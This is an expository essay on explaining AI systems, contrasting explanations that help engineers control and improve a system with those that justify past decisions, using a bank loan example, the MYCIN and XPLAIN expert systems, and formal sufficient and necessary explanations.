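# Explaining AI Systems to Improve Them and to Justify Their Decisions

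## The two purposes an AI explanation is asked to serve

An explanation of an AI system is an account of how the system works or why it produced a particular output. Banks, employers and public agencies use such systems to help make decisions about people. Engineers want explanations so that they can predict what a system will do next and improve it. Courts, regulators and complaints officers want them to judge whether a decision that someone has already made with a system's help was acceptable.

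Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its scoring system rates the applicant a poor risk, and the applicant complains. An engineer and a complaints officer at the bank would both say they want to know why the bank refused, but they need the answer for different purposes. The engineer wants to know what must change so that the system scores such people better, and can do that job well without settling whether the bank treated this applicant properly. The officer wants to know whether this refusal was acceptable under the rules that applied on the day, and can uphold or overturn it without changing the software.

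### From data to decision

The scoring system is built around a trained model, a mathematical function that turns information about a case into a prediction. Its internal numbers, or parameters, come from past cases, not from rules a programmer wrote. As Zerilli describes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, developers commonly collect pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ describes a case and yᵢ is the known answer, and fit the function to them. Zerilli's example is labelled pictures of cats and dogs. For a bank, xᵢ would hold a past borrower's income, debts and payment history, and yᵢ would record whether that borrower repaid. Each item in x is an input feature. The model takes a new applicant's features and returns an output, such as an estimated probability of default.

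The model outputs a score, but the bank chose to rely on that score and set the cut-off at which it refuses. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, takes from Kieron O'Hara the point that models have no decision-making power of their own, and that how administrators act on an output is separate from the mechanism that generated it. A full account of the refusal must therefore include the bank's choices as well as the model's workings.

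### Cause, justification and control

A causal explanation is an account of what in the input, the model or its training produced an output. It can be complete and true without showing whether the refusal was fair. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, quotes David Lewis's formula that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. Miller adds that people rarely want the whole history. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they settle for one or two causes. The answer depends on which alternative they have in mind. The engineer may ask why the model scored this applicant below others who went on to repay, and the officer may ask why the bank refused when its lending policy seemed to allow approval. True answers to those two questions might have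 few facts in common.

A justification consists of reasons showing that a past decision was acceptable under the norms that applied to it. Those norms may come from a statute, a lending policy or ordinary fairness, and they can't be found by inspecting the model. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) draws a comparison with judges. People expect a judgment to give the facts of the case, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not a description of the judge's brain activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it), and argues that technical explanations of AI belong to the context of discovery. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*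 (2026) separates factual explanations, which concern the inputs and procedures that influenced an outcome, from normative ones, which concern why the standards themselves are just, and warns that one does not supply the other.

The comparison with judges also shows that the causes of a decision can count for or against its justification, even though a list of causes is not itself a justification. A judge's published reasons can hide a bias, and few people would accept a refusal as justified merely because someone found respectable grounds for it afterwards. If the applicant's religion drove the score, a well-argued letter about affordability does not justify the refusal.

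Authors use "justification" in different ways. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use it for the question of whether using a model at all is defensible, across everyone it might affect. That question is wider than the complaints officer's. A bank may have excellent grounds for using its model and still refuse one applicant wrongly, for instance because a clerk mistyped an income.

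Finally, control means using an explanation to predict, repair or improve what a system will do next. Causal explanations seem well suited to this. Yao adopts a "manipulationist" account of causation, on which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability, so identifying a cause also identifies a possible point of intervention. But the engineer may not be able to intervene there, and the same change may not help with the next thousand applicants.

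### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, and a global explanation concerns the whole model. In Górski's example, income has half the weight across all of a model's cases, but credit history decides the case at hand. An applicant given only the global figure would misunderstand the decision. Engineers and complaints officers can each need both kinds of explanation. Engineers often start from a single failure, and an officer who suspects unequal treatment has to look at other applicants too. *Artificial intelligence explainability* bases the choice on why a person wants the explanation and when they need it, since some people need one before a system goes into use and others only after a decision.

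How much anyone can read off a model directly depends on the model. A person can take in a simple linear formula all at once. A long list of rules is too big for that, though an expert can still inspect it piece by piece. With a deep neural network, Zerilli observes, every calculation is open to inspection and the inspection helps very little, because the inputs interact in too many ways for anyone to disentangle. (Zerilli's classification puts human beings in the same group.)

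For such models people usually turn to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output. One such method, LIME, builds a simpler model that approximates the complex one around a single case. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares these approximations to Newtonian physics, which works for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can use it safely, but a lay person who takes it for a description of the model may not be able to.

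Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Explanations read directly from the model have an advantage here over post hoc ones. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls it vital to know which kind one has before using it to correct faults or establish accountability, because a post hoc explanation may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the underlying fault.

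Two forms of explanation come up again and again:

- A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to one output: "the applicant's age, 55, contributed 40 per cent towards the rejection", to use Górski's example.
- A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output: in Huang and Grote's example, the bank would have approved the loan had income been $5,000 higher.

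Neither sentence contains a norm. The engineer may read the figure for age as a sign that the model has learned a spurious pattern. The same figure leads the complaints officer to ask whether the law allows a lender to consider age at all, which the officer cannot answer from the figure.

### Accountability

The officer's question is part of accountability, which Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, applied the definition to models that locate a smartphone in a mine from the local magnetic field. They retested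 the models, unchanged, 34 months after the training campaign, traced the lost accuracy to several causes, and presented the result as the kind of evidence that a deployer owes to a forum.

In the loan case the actor is the bank, because Bovens's actors are people and organisations. The bank therefore has to justify the refusal, however large a part the model played in it. The forum is whoever reviews the decision, which could be a court, a regulator, an auditor or, since Bovens allows a forum inside an organisation, the complaints officer. The exchange usually has three stages. First, the bank informs the reviewer, for which it needs a decision record, meaning the stored inputs, model version, rule, authority and steps behind this one decision. Then the reviewer questions the account, asking, for example, whether the income figure was right and who approved the cut-off. Finally, the reviewer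 makes a judgement, which may have consequences. These need not be formal penalties. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums even though many cannot impose penalties, because they can be very effective in securing redress.

Transparency alone does not meet this definition of accountability. If the bank published its source code, that might be useful, but no particular forum would be questioning the bank about this refusal. Bovens also points out that actors often answer to many forums at once, each with its own criteria. A court will test whether the refusal was lawful, while an auditor may care more about whether the lending process is efficient, so an account that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

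Accountability concerns past conduct and "basically takes place ex post", according to *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. But it also affects what happens next because, as Bovens notes, actors who expect a bad judgement adjust their policies in advance. They may also adjust the accounts they give. Bovens calls accountability a form of control, in a broad sense that includes orders, incentives and laws. An engineer who uses an explanation to repair a model wants something narrower.

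### Who wants to know what happens next

Looking forward also covers several activities. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast the system builder, who asks whether the system is working as intended, with the decision subject, the person the decision is about, who may ask, "What could I do differently to get a favourable outcome next time?" There is also the user, here the loan officer who sees a score on the screen and must decide whether to follow it.

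The developer uses an explanation to change the system, and succeeds if the system does better on later cases. The user takes the system as it is and tries to predict when it will fail. According to *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, some users whose main concern is safety need only know the common ways a system fails and when not to trust it. More explanation can even do harm. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports from earlier research that explanations can raise users' confidence without making their judgements more accurate, and that the benefit depends largely on whether an explanation lets people check the output.

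The decision subject changes only their own situation, not the system or the reliance on it. Researchers call advice on making such a change "recourse". They distinguish it from "contestability", which is about giving the subject enough information to demand that the bank revoke its decision.

An explanation can serve one of these uses without serving the other, and the two can even work against each other. Suppose the model puts far too much weight on income. "Earn $5,000 more" is still good advice to the applicant, who follows it and gets the loan, but the flaw remains. If the engineer finds and corrects the flaw, the system improves, but the advice the bank gave last month may no longer hold.

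### How researchers divide the purposes

The literature already separates these purposes, though authors divide them differently. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) reports four reasons for seeking an explanation from Adadi and Berrada's survey of the field, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018): to justify decisions, to enhance control, to improve models and to discover new knowledge. Control and improvement both concern what a system will do in future, so a two-way division can treat them together. Discovery is separate, because a scientist who searches a model for a new hypothesis has no decision to justify and may have no fault to fix.

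Zerilli studies only explanations that purport to justify automated decisions, leaving aside control and improvement, on the ground that most research on explainable AI is meant for justification. Górski says nearly the opposite, that the methods are aimed mainly at technical staff and that banks using interpretable models do so mainly to improve them. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) are closer to Górski. They distinguish "inside" explanations, which help experts with debugging and validation, from the "outside" explanations that society asks for, and find that current methods often fail to provide the latter. These views probably conflict less than they seem to, because Zerilli describes the purpose of the research, whereas the others describe what its tools deliver and to whom, which can easily differ from that purpose.

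Zerilli's view of what justification requires is more contentious. On this view, an explanation is often good enough for assessing a decision if it has roughly the form of everyday reasons, with beliefs and aims, and tracks how the system behaves, even if it isn't faithful to the underlying computation. An engineer looking for a fault could hardly accept that standard. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, also holds that the ability to explain decisions is what ultimately matters, and that decisions made with the support of an opaque system can be explained as long as the AI has the right role.

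Yao distinguishes four types of explanation. Diagnostic explanations identify the mechanisms behind a particular output, and expectation explanations describe a model's general regularities. Explication makes an output understandable to a particular person. Role explanations place the model in its social setting and bear on whether anyone should be using it there. In Yao's example of a wrong prescription, checking whether the prescriber was a trained doctor helps establish whether they should have been prescribing at all, but not whether they misjudged the case or a diagnostic instrument failed. Yao argues that restoring accountability after an error takes both diagnostic and role explanations, which suggests that the complaints officer cannot simply leave the search for causes to the engineer.

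In air accident investigation, another of Yao's examples, a single report serves both purposes. Investigators start from the flight recorder, which stores the state of the aircraft just before the crash, but the causes often lie elsewhere, with the crew, the maintenance or the operating procedures. The final report recommends how to prevent the next accident, and investigators must also use it to account to the public and to bereaved families. Can an explanation of an AI system likewise help an engineer control what the system does next and show a reviewer whether a past decision was acceptable? And what is lost if the people who produce explanations shape them to satisfy whoever will judge the decision?

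## How debugging traces became justifications in early expert systems

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and their treatment. MYCIN was an expert system: it reasoned with if-then rules that its developers had written with the help of medical specialists. The developers first wanted explanations to help them find faults in the program. They then gave physicians much the same explanations as reasons to accept its advice.

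During a consultation, MYCIN asked the physician for facts about the patient when it needed them to apply a rule. Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, added a debugging command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in LISP, the system's programming language. As members of the project recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, people at the weekly research meetings then acknowledged that the same rule in English would give a physician "a partial justification of the question". So the team wrote English phrases for the components of the rules, which the program combined into translations.

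*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints one rule in both LISP and English. The rule's first condition is (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) in LISP and "the gram stain of the organism is gramneg" in English. If the organism is also round, the rule concludes that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The English translation let physicians read the rule but added no information to the LISP version.

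The MYCIN team seems to have extended explanations to physicians without much debate. In a 1973 essay, Gorry, who worked on medical AI at MIT, had argued that a program must explain its steps so that experts can correct them. It seemed "immediately intuitive" to the team that the eventual users needed explanations too. Project members later listed both debugging and persuasion among their reasons for wanting explanations. They noted that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice and must therefore understand why that advice is appropriate.

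### WHY and HOW

Randall Davis expanded RULE into two commands, WHY and HOW, during his thesis work on TEIRESIAS, a program that helped experts inspect and extend MYCIN's rules. Both commands relied on the way MYCIN searched for an answer. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and found the rules that could settle it. If it was still unknown whether a rule's condition was true, that condition became a subgoal with its own rules. When no rule could help, MYCIN asked the physician. The program stored all this in a "history tree", where each node held a goal, the rules tried for it, and the reason for any rule's failure.

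WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. Scott and colleagues show the commands at work when MYCIN asks whether a patient acquired an infection in hospital:

1. The physician types WHY. MYCIN prints the goal one level up, which is to find the organism's category, and the rule that links the question to it. Three conditions of the rule already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.
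2. The physician types WHY again. MYCIN moves up another level and replies that it needs the category in order to determine the organism's identity, and prints the rule for that step.
3. The physician types HOW 1.3, to ask how the program established the condition about oxygen, which has that number in the printout. MYCIN moves down the tree and cites a rule that gave 0.8 for an organism that can live either way and 0.2 for one that cannot tolerate oxygen.
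4. The physician types HOW 1.1, to ask about the gram stain. MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question that the physician had answered.

This was very good for control. If MYCIN named the wrong organism, a developer could follow the tree down to the faulty rule or mistaken entry. The explanation was also faithful, since it came from a record of what the program had done. A reviewer could also have used parts of it, such as the fourth reply, to tell whether an error came from the program or from the person who supplied the facts. Present-day decision records keep the same kind of information, which would reveal the mistyped income in the loan case.

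### Reasons missing from the rules

According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), MYCIN's WHY command meant "Why do you want this information?", which is a much narrower question than a physician might suppose. The program answered by finding the rule that used the information and the goal that the rule served. Davis had pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer "why" in any other sense, so a physician who doubted a rule could have it printed but could not get a justification for it.

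Clancey ran into this problem while trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, but the program contained no reason for it. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth, which is undesirable. Clancey called such arguments "support knowledge". Most of this argument is causal, but calling discoloured teeth undesirable is a value judgement, and the causal facts alone are no reason to withhold the drug. A physician who knows the whole argument also knows when to break the rule, for instance when the infection might kill the child and tetracycline would not. Here, the knowledge that justifies the rule also improves decisions in cases the rule's author did not foresee.

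Other questions about MYCIN's behavior had true answers that did not justify it. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Rule 535 mentions alcoholism and rule 543 mentions steroids, so the program considered alcoholism first. The rule numbers fully explain what caused the order of its questions, but they give no medical reason for it.

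The certainty factors raised a similar difficulty. Clancey found that in MYCIN's causal rules they generally combined probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, because they also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. Rule 543, for example, gives 0.4 for *E. coli* in certain patients on steroids. A physician can't tell how much of that figure reflects the likelihood of *E. coli* and how much reflects the danger of missing it. A developer could run and test the rule without separating the two, but anyone judging whether the treatment was reasonable would want to know each separately.

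Clancey doubted that the experts knew all these reasons and had merely left them out. Physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. MYCIN had also performed well without any support knowledge. Clancey used "justify" mainly to mean making a rule understandable, and less to mean vindicating it. A reviewer needs the rule to be vindicated, which takes more than making it understandable.

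### The calcium example

William Swartout found the same gap in another program. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor, developed at MIT, recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, while Swartout answered them and recorded the sessions. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) describes the trials as informal. He did not formally analyse the recordings, so they show what kinds of question arose but not how often.

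The program's explanation routines could answer questions about method, such as how it calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. Other questions were about reasons, such as "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program could not have given that answer.

Its treatment of calcium shows why. The explanation routines turned the program's code, or a trace of its execution, into English. For calcium in the blood the steps were:

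- If the calcium level is above 10, or the patient is receiving intravenous calcium, set the reduction factor to 0.75 and add "hypercalcemia" to the reasons for reduction.
- Otherwise set the factor to 1.00 and remove "hypercalcemia" from the reasons.

Suppose a patient would otherwise receive 0.20 milligrams. At a calcium level of 9, the factor is 1.00 and the dose stays the same, but at 11 the factor is 0.75 and the dose falls to 0.15 milligrams. A developer can check from the trace that the program compared the level with 10 and chose the right factor. But a physician who typed "why?" when the program asked for the calcium level learned only that the program's top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium.

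The medical reason is that high calcium increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Digitalis also increases automaticity, and together they can cause a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. None of this appears in the trace. The program kept a list called "reasons of reduction", but the entry "hypercalcemia" was only a label, with nothing to connect it to the heart. A program can therefore reduce a dose correctly without containing the reason for the reduction. Swartout compares the programmer to a cook who bakes a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

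The trace also contained material that physicians had no use for. When the program checked for an underactive thyroid, it reported each time it moved the condition from one internal list to another. According to Gilbert, such difficulties arose because these explanations were a by-product of the program's inference. Their structure therefore followed that of its knowledge base, which users often found hard to understand.

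### Keeping the design reasons

Swartout's remedy was to record the reasons while the program was being written. In his system, XPLAIN, an automatic programmer wrote the code of the digitalis adviser and recorded how it derived each part. It drew on a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model contained causal facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis all increase automaticity. The principles were methods for acting on such facts. One was, in effect, that the physician should give less of a drug if a finding in the patient causes a dangerous condition that the drug also causes.

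To write the part of the program that guards against poisoning, the automatic programmer searched the domain model for findings that fitted this principle. It found two, high calcium and low potassium, and for each it created a step that tests for the finding and reduces the dose if the finding is present. It then broke each step into smaller ones until it reached operations built into the system. This produced a tree, called the "refinement structure", that ran from the general goal of administering digitalis down to the individual steps of the code.

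When a physician asked why the program had requested the calcium level, XPLAIN located the step in this tree and translated the principle and causal facts behind it into English. The explanation said that the system was anticipating digitalis toxicity and that increased calcium causes increased automaticity, so the system would reduce the dose if it observed increased calcium. XPLAIN left out the record-keeping steps because the developers had marked which steps mattered medically.

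This reply is much closer to a justification than the trace was. It needs both the domain model, which supplies the cause, and the domain principle, which supplies the standard of careful prescribing. But Swartout's sample replies give no reason for reducing the dose by a quarter instead of a tenth, or for setting the threshold at 10. If too small a dose harmed a patient, a reviewer would probably ask about those numbers.

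Writing down causes could also help to correct the program. The old version treated thyroid function and advanced age as sensitivities to digitalis. By the time of XPLAIN, Swartout and colleagues had come to think this was wrong, because both tend to slow the excretion of the drug rather than make the patient more sensitive to it. A causal model can record that difference, which the old program's list of sensitivities could not.

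Neches, Swartout and Moore carried the idea further in the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which explicitly aimed to make systems easier to maintain as well as to improve their explanations. In the project's final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris calls the two goals complementary because both require developers to state a system's knowledge explicitly and keep different kinds of knowledge separate. One prototype advised programmers on improving their LISP code. A conventional system would contain only a rule to replace the command SETQ with SETF. The prototype also stored the reason for the rule, which is that SETF has more general uses and that replacing a command with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain. Paris concedes that some programmers will disagree, but argues that the reason is especially important to them because it shows them why the system made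 the recommendation. A maintainer who shares their doubts would also know which assumption to change.

The extra work falls mainly on the people who build the system. They have to state its causal facts and principles before the program exists, and these are hard to recover from a working program. When Clancey's group recast MYCIN's rules in a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to work out what the rules were for. Clancey warned that such analysis could turn an expert into "a taxonomist of his or her own knowledge". Swartout kept the task manageable by setting aside several hard problems of automatic programming, including how to choose between alternative ways of writing the same code. Even so, his system could not explain the built-in operations at the bottom of the tree. Paris calls capturing a system's complete design rationale "a daunting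 task", and the project recorded only the parts that mattered most for good explanations.

Users may also have gained less than maintainers did. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, calls XPLAIN's explanations excellent but judges their content best suited to the knowledge engineer, who builds and maintains the system.

### Separating the explanation from the reasoning

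Wick had already proposed a different remedy with William Thompson. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they argued that an explanation for users often has to "substantially reorganize the actual line of reasoning" and add information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a second problem, to be solved by a separate process with its own knowledge of the subject.

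In this scheme, the line of reasoning is the series of steps that the expert system followed. The second process constructs the line of explanation by finding plausible connections between some of those steps and drawing on other sources, such as textbook knowledge. The two can differ considerably. Wick suggests that if the system's strategy is too complicated for a particular user, the explanation could substitute a simpler approach to the same problem. Wick defends this by comparing it to what human experts do, since they often remember only part of how they solved a problem and reconstruct the rest when asked.

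Clancey's observations of physicians give the comparison some support. Physicians usually reached a diagnosis through loose associations between findings and diseases, rather than by working forward from causes. They then used a causal argument to check that everything fitted. On this view, medical reasoning already has a line of explanation separate from the reasoning that produces the diagnosis.

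The approach also lets developers choose whatever method solves the problem best, without worrying so much about whether users could follow it. But because the explanation may depart from the program's reasoning, it can hide a fault in that reasoning. Suppose a coding error makes the digitalis program read a normal calcium level as high, so it reduces the dose. The patient happens to have damaged heart muscle, another recognised reason for caution with digitalis, and a reconstructive explainer cites the damage as the reason for the reduction. The physician receives a sound reason for a lower dose, and a reviewer might well accept the prescription. The developer gets no hint of the error, and the next patient, whose heart muscle is healthy, gets too little of the drug.

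How likely this is depends on how closely the second process must follow the record of the first. Wick and Thompson make the explanation depend partly on the actual reasoning, but developers who maintain two bodies of knowledge can still change one and forget to update the other. Swartout had made the same complaint about a much simpler technique, in which programmers wrote explanations in advance and stored them as text beside the code.

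An explanation can also work well for its audience and be false. Clancey reports that teachers had long told medical students to think of bacteria "eating glucose", to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, but it still leads students to the right inference. That may be good enough for a memory aid. It would be a poor defence of a treatment decision, and a researcher who took it literally would look for the mechanism in the wrong place. (Much the same worry about faithfulness now arises over the reasons that language models state for their answers.)

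Wick saw a possible benefit for control in separating the line of explanation from the line of reasoning. A system may contain rules that it has learned from experience and that nobody has checked. A second process that tries to justify such a rule from other knowledge may find exceptions that the learning process missed. The explanation's independence from the reasoning helps here, but only if someone treats a failure to find a good reason as evidence against the rule. An explainer that keeps searching until it finds an acceptable reason would discard that evidence.

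### Justification or design rationale

Ten years after the original analysis of MYCIN, Clancey had doubts about calling any of these accounts justifications. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls having thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey preferred "design rationale", because people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. A design rationale should describe how the previous version fell short in use, so that people can develop a better one. For the tetracycline rule, that would mean recording what went wrong with earlier prescribing advice as well as what the drug does to teeth.

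This claim is more modest and leans towards control. It also affects both remedies. XPLAIN could show which principle had produced a step, but not whether that principle was a good one. A reconstructed explanation is more open to this objection, because its author can choose among several plausible arguments after the decision. In either case, a reviewer would have to weigh the reasons offered against others that the developers had not stored, or had stored but not shown.

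Clancey also criticised the team's assumptions about the people who received explanations. The team expected explanations to help experts improve the program, but to teach everyone else. It assumed that users lacked knowledge, so it didn't plan for them to disagree. With hindsight, Clancey would have given medical students the original MYCIN, challenged them to find patients in the clinic whose cases it failed on, and asked them to explain why.

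## When one explanation can answer both questions

MYCIN's developers and the physicians who used it needed different things from its explanations, but part of the trouble lay in the program, which lacked the reasons for its own rules. A simpler system can avoid that defect. Suppose a bank refuses a loan exactly when

D and (H or S)

is true, where D stands for a recent default, H for high debt and S for a short credit history. The bank has published the rule along with its reasons, and nobody objects to them. Someone with a recent default, high debt and a short credit history applies, and the bank refuses. Even here, an explanation can be true and can support the refusal without giving anyone a way to change it.

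### Sufficient and necessary explanations

Researchers who study explanations with formal logic distinguish sufficient explanations from necessary ones. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines both by comparing the actual case with other possible cases. Let v be the actual case, c its outcome, and κ the rule that assigns an outcome to every possible case x.

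- A set of facts A is sufficient if κ(x) = c for every x that agrees with v on all the facts in A.
- A set of facts B is necessary if κ(x) ≠ c for at least one x that agrees with v on all the facts outside B.

In both definitions the set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would pass the same test.

The refused applicant has two sufficient explanations, {D, H} and {D, S}. Given the default and the high debt, the bank refuses whatever the credit history is, and neither fact is enough without the other. The applicant also has two necessary explanations, {D} and {H, S}. Without the default, the bank approves the loan. If the default stays, both the debt and the credit history have to change for the bank to approve it.

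Suppose the bank's letter gives "default and high debt" as the explanation. Both facts are true, and under the rule they are enough to justify the refusal. A complaints officer who accepts the rule can check them and uphold the decision. But if the applicant pays off the debt and changes nothing else, the bank will refuse again, because the default and the short credit history remain. An engineer who relied on the letter to predict the system's behaviour would wrongly expect an approval.

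Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, avoid this mistake by saying that a decision will stick even if one thing changes, because of something else. In the loan case, the refusal would stick even if the debt were low, because of the default and the short credit history. They use "because" on its own only when a decision has a single sufficient explanation, so on their usage the bank could not say that it refused because of the default and high debt. Most people speak more loosely. This does little harm to a reviewer who wants to know whether the refusal has adequate grounds, but it can mislead anyone who wants to predict the next decision.

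A characteristic can be part of a necessary explanation without being necessary itself. High debt is part of a necessary explanation of this refusal, even though the bank would have refused without it. Darwiche and Hirth call a single characteristic necessary only if it appears in every sufficient explanation, and here only the default does.

Necessary explanations promise even less when a fact can take many values. If income alone is a necessary explanation, then some other income would have changed the outcome, but a lower one presumably would not. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a stronger kind of explanation, which gives new values for some facts, lists the facts that must stay as they are, and guarantees a different outcome. Take an applicant with a default and high debt but a long credit history. Low debt would guarantee approval as long as the credit history stayed long.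 (Advice on recourse needs this sort of guarantee.)

Sometimes one set of facts is both sufficient and necessary for a prediction. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses a small decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. The tree predicts that this person will skip anything long, so length alone guarantees the prediction for a long book. For one such book in the example, changing only the length also reverses the prediction, so "it is long" answers both questions.

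The set can also contain several facts. Suppose the bank instead refused anyone with at least two of D, H and S. For an applicant with all three, any two would guarantee refusal, and the applicant would have to change any two to get the loan. Under that rule, "default and high debt" would be a good explanation for both purposes. Under the original rule it is good for only one, and nobody can tell from the letter's wording which rule the bank uses.

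### A justified refusal from a faulty system

So far the software has applied the rule to the right facts. Now suppose that when an applicant's credit file is missing, the software records a short credit history even though the applicant's history is long. This fault occurs in 200 of 1,000 refusals. All 200 applicants have a recent default, because the bank would not have refused them without one, but only 50 have high debt.

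| Group of refusals | Number | Carries the fault | Correct on the true facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history recorded correctly | 800 | No | Yes |
| Credit history wrong, high debt | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Credit history wrong, debt not high | 150 | Yes | No |

The 50 refusals in the middle row are still justified, because the default and the high debt are real and the rule requires nothing else. The 150 refusals in the last row are wrong, because the bank should have approved those loans given the true facts.

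A complaints officer who upholds one of the 50 refusals is right to do so, because the refusal follows from the published rule and the true facts, though the officer might criticise the bank's record-keeping. The system still needs repair, because if one of these applicants pays off the debt and applies again, the fault alone will cause another refusal. An engineer could also underestimate the problem by rerunning the old cases after the repair and counting only the decisions that change. The engineer would count 150 cases, although the fault affected 200.

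Whether an explanation of one of the 50 reveals the fault to the officer depends on which sufficient set the bank reports. The bank could report "default and high debt", which is true but doesn't reveal the fault. If it instead reports "default and short credit history", the explanation matches how the software made the decision but is false about the applicant. An officer who checks the credit history will discover the error, and may then overturn a refusal that had other good grounds.

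For the 150 wrong refusals, the bank can report only the default and the supposedly short credit history. An officer who obtains the true history can correct the decision. But one false entry looks much like any other mistake, such as the clerk's mistyped income. To find out that missing files cause the error, someone has to compare several cases and know which files were missing. An explanation of a single refusal does not contain that information. The comparison can be small. If an auditor checks ten of the 1,000 refusals, chosen at random, against the true credit histories, the chance of finding at least two with the fault is a little over 60 per cent.

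Darwiche and Hirth's work suggests a qualification, because one decision can sometimes expose a defect in the rule itself. In their example, a college admits applicants with good grades if they have passed an entrance exam, are male or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, has passed the exam and comes from a rich town. Her admission has two sufficient explanations: good grades with the exam, and good grades with the rich town. The decision is unbiased because the first explanation would have been enough to admit her wherever she came from. But the mention of the rich town in the second proves that the rule treats some other applicants unfairly. For example, Nancy and Heather both have good grades and have failed the exam, but the college admits only Heather, who comes from a rich town.

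According to their theorems, a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient explanations includes a protected characteristic. A classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has at least one such explanation. A reviewer can therefore show that Lisa's admission was unbiased by finding one sufficient explanation that includes no protected characteristic. An engineer checking the classifier for bias wants to see all the sufficient explanations, because another one may include a protected characteristic.

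The loan fault is harder to find this way because it lies in the data, not the rule. A full list for one of the 50 refusals would include the short credit history, which an engineer could then check, but the list would not show that the entry was false.

### Reproducing a crash and avoiding one

The same distinction matters to engineers who investigate failures. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, studied simulated cars that a neural network steered around obstacles. They argue that sufficient explanations suit an engineer who wants to reproduce a crash to collect more examples of the failure, while necessary explanations suit one who wants to find out how the car could have avoided it.

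Their test for a sufficient explanation starts from an empty track. The engineer looks for a minimal set of obstacles that, when put back, make the car crash as it did before. The test for a necessary explanation starts from the full scene. The engineer looks for a minimal set of obstacles whose removal prevents that crash, though the car might still fail in another way, such as by hitting a different obstacle.

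In one of their scenes, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 therefore achieves nothing, because the other set is still on the track. Removing 1 and 3 together does change the outcome, but those two obstacles could not have caused the crash by themselves. (Removing obstacle 6 would also work, since that is the one the car hits, but nobody learns much from that.)

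Trying every combination of obstacles takes a long time, so Yaacov and colleagues built a faster search. It removes random groups of obstacles 50 times and checks which removals change the outcome. It then estimates each obstacle's "responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. In the loan case, the default would score 1, and high debt and short credit history would score ½ each. The search removes obstacles in order of their estimated scores until the outcome changes, then puts back any that didn't need to be removed.

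They tested this on 15 kinds of track in two simulators, with 100 crashes on each kind and 15 to 19 obstacles in every scene. They kept the obstacle that the car had hit in place, so that the search had to find something more interesting. The search needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction varied widely. On one track in LiteRacer, the simpler simulator, the average fell from 264 runs to 60. On a curved track in MetaDrive, it fell only from 340 to 324, because the 50 trial removals offset most of the reduction.

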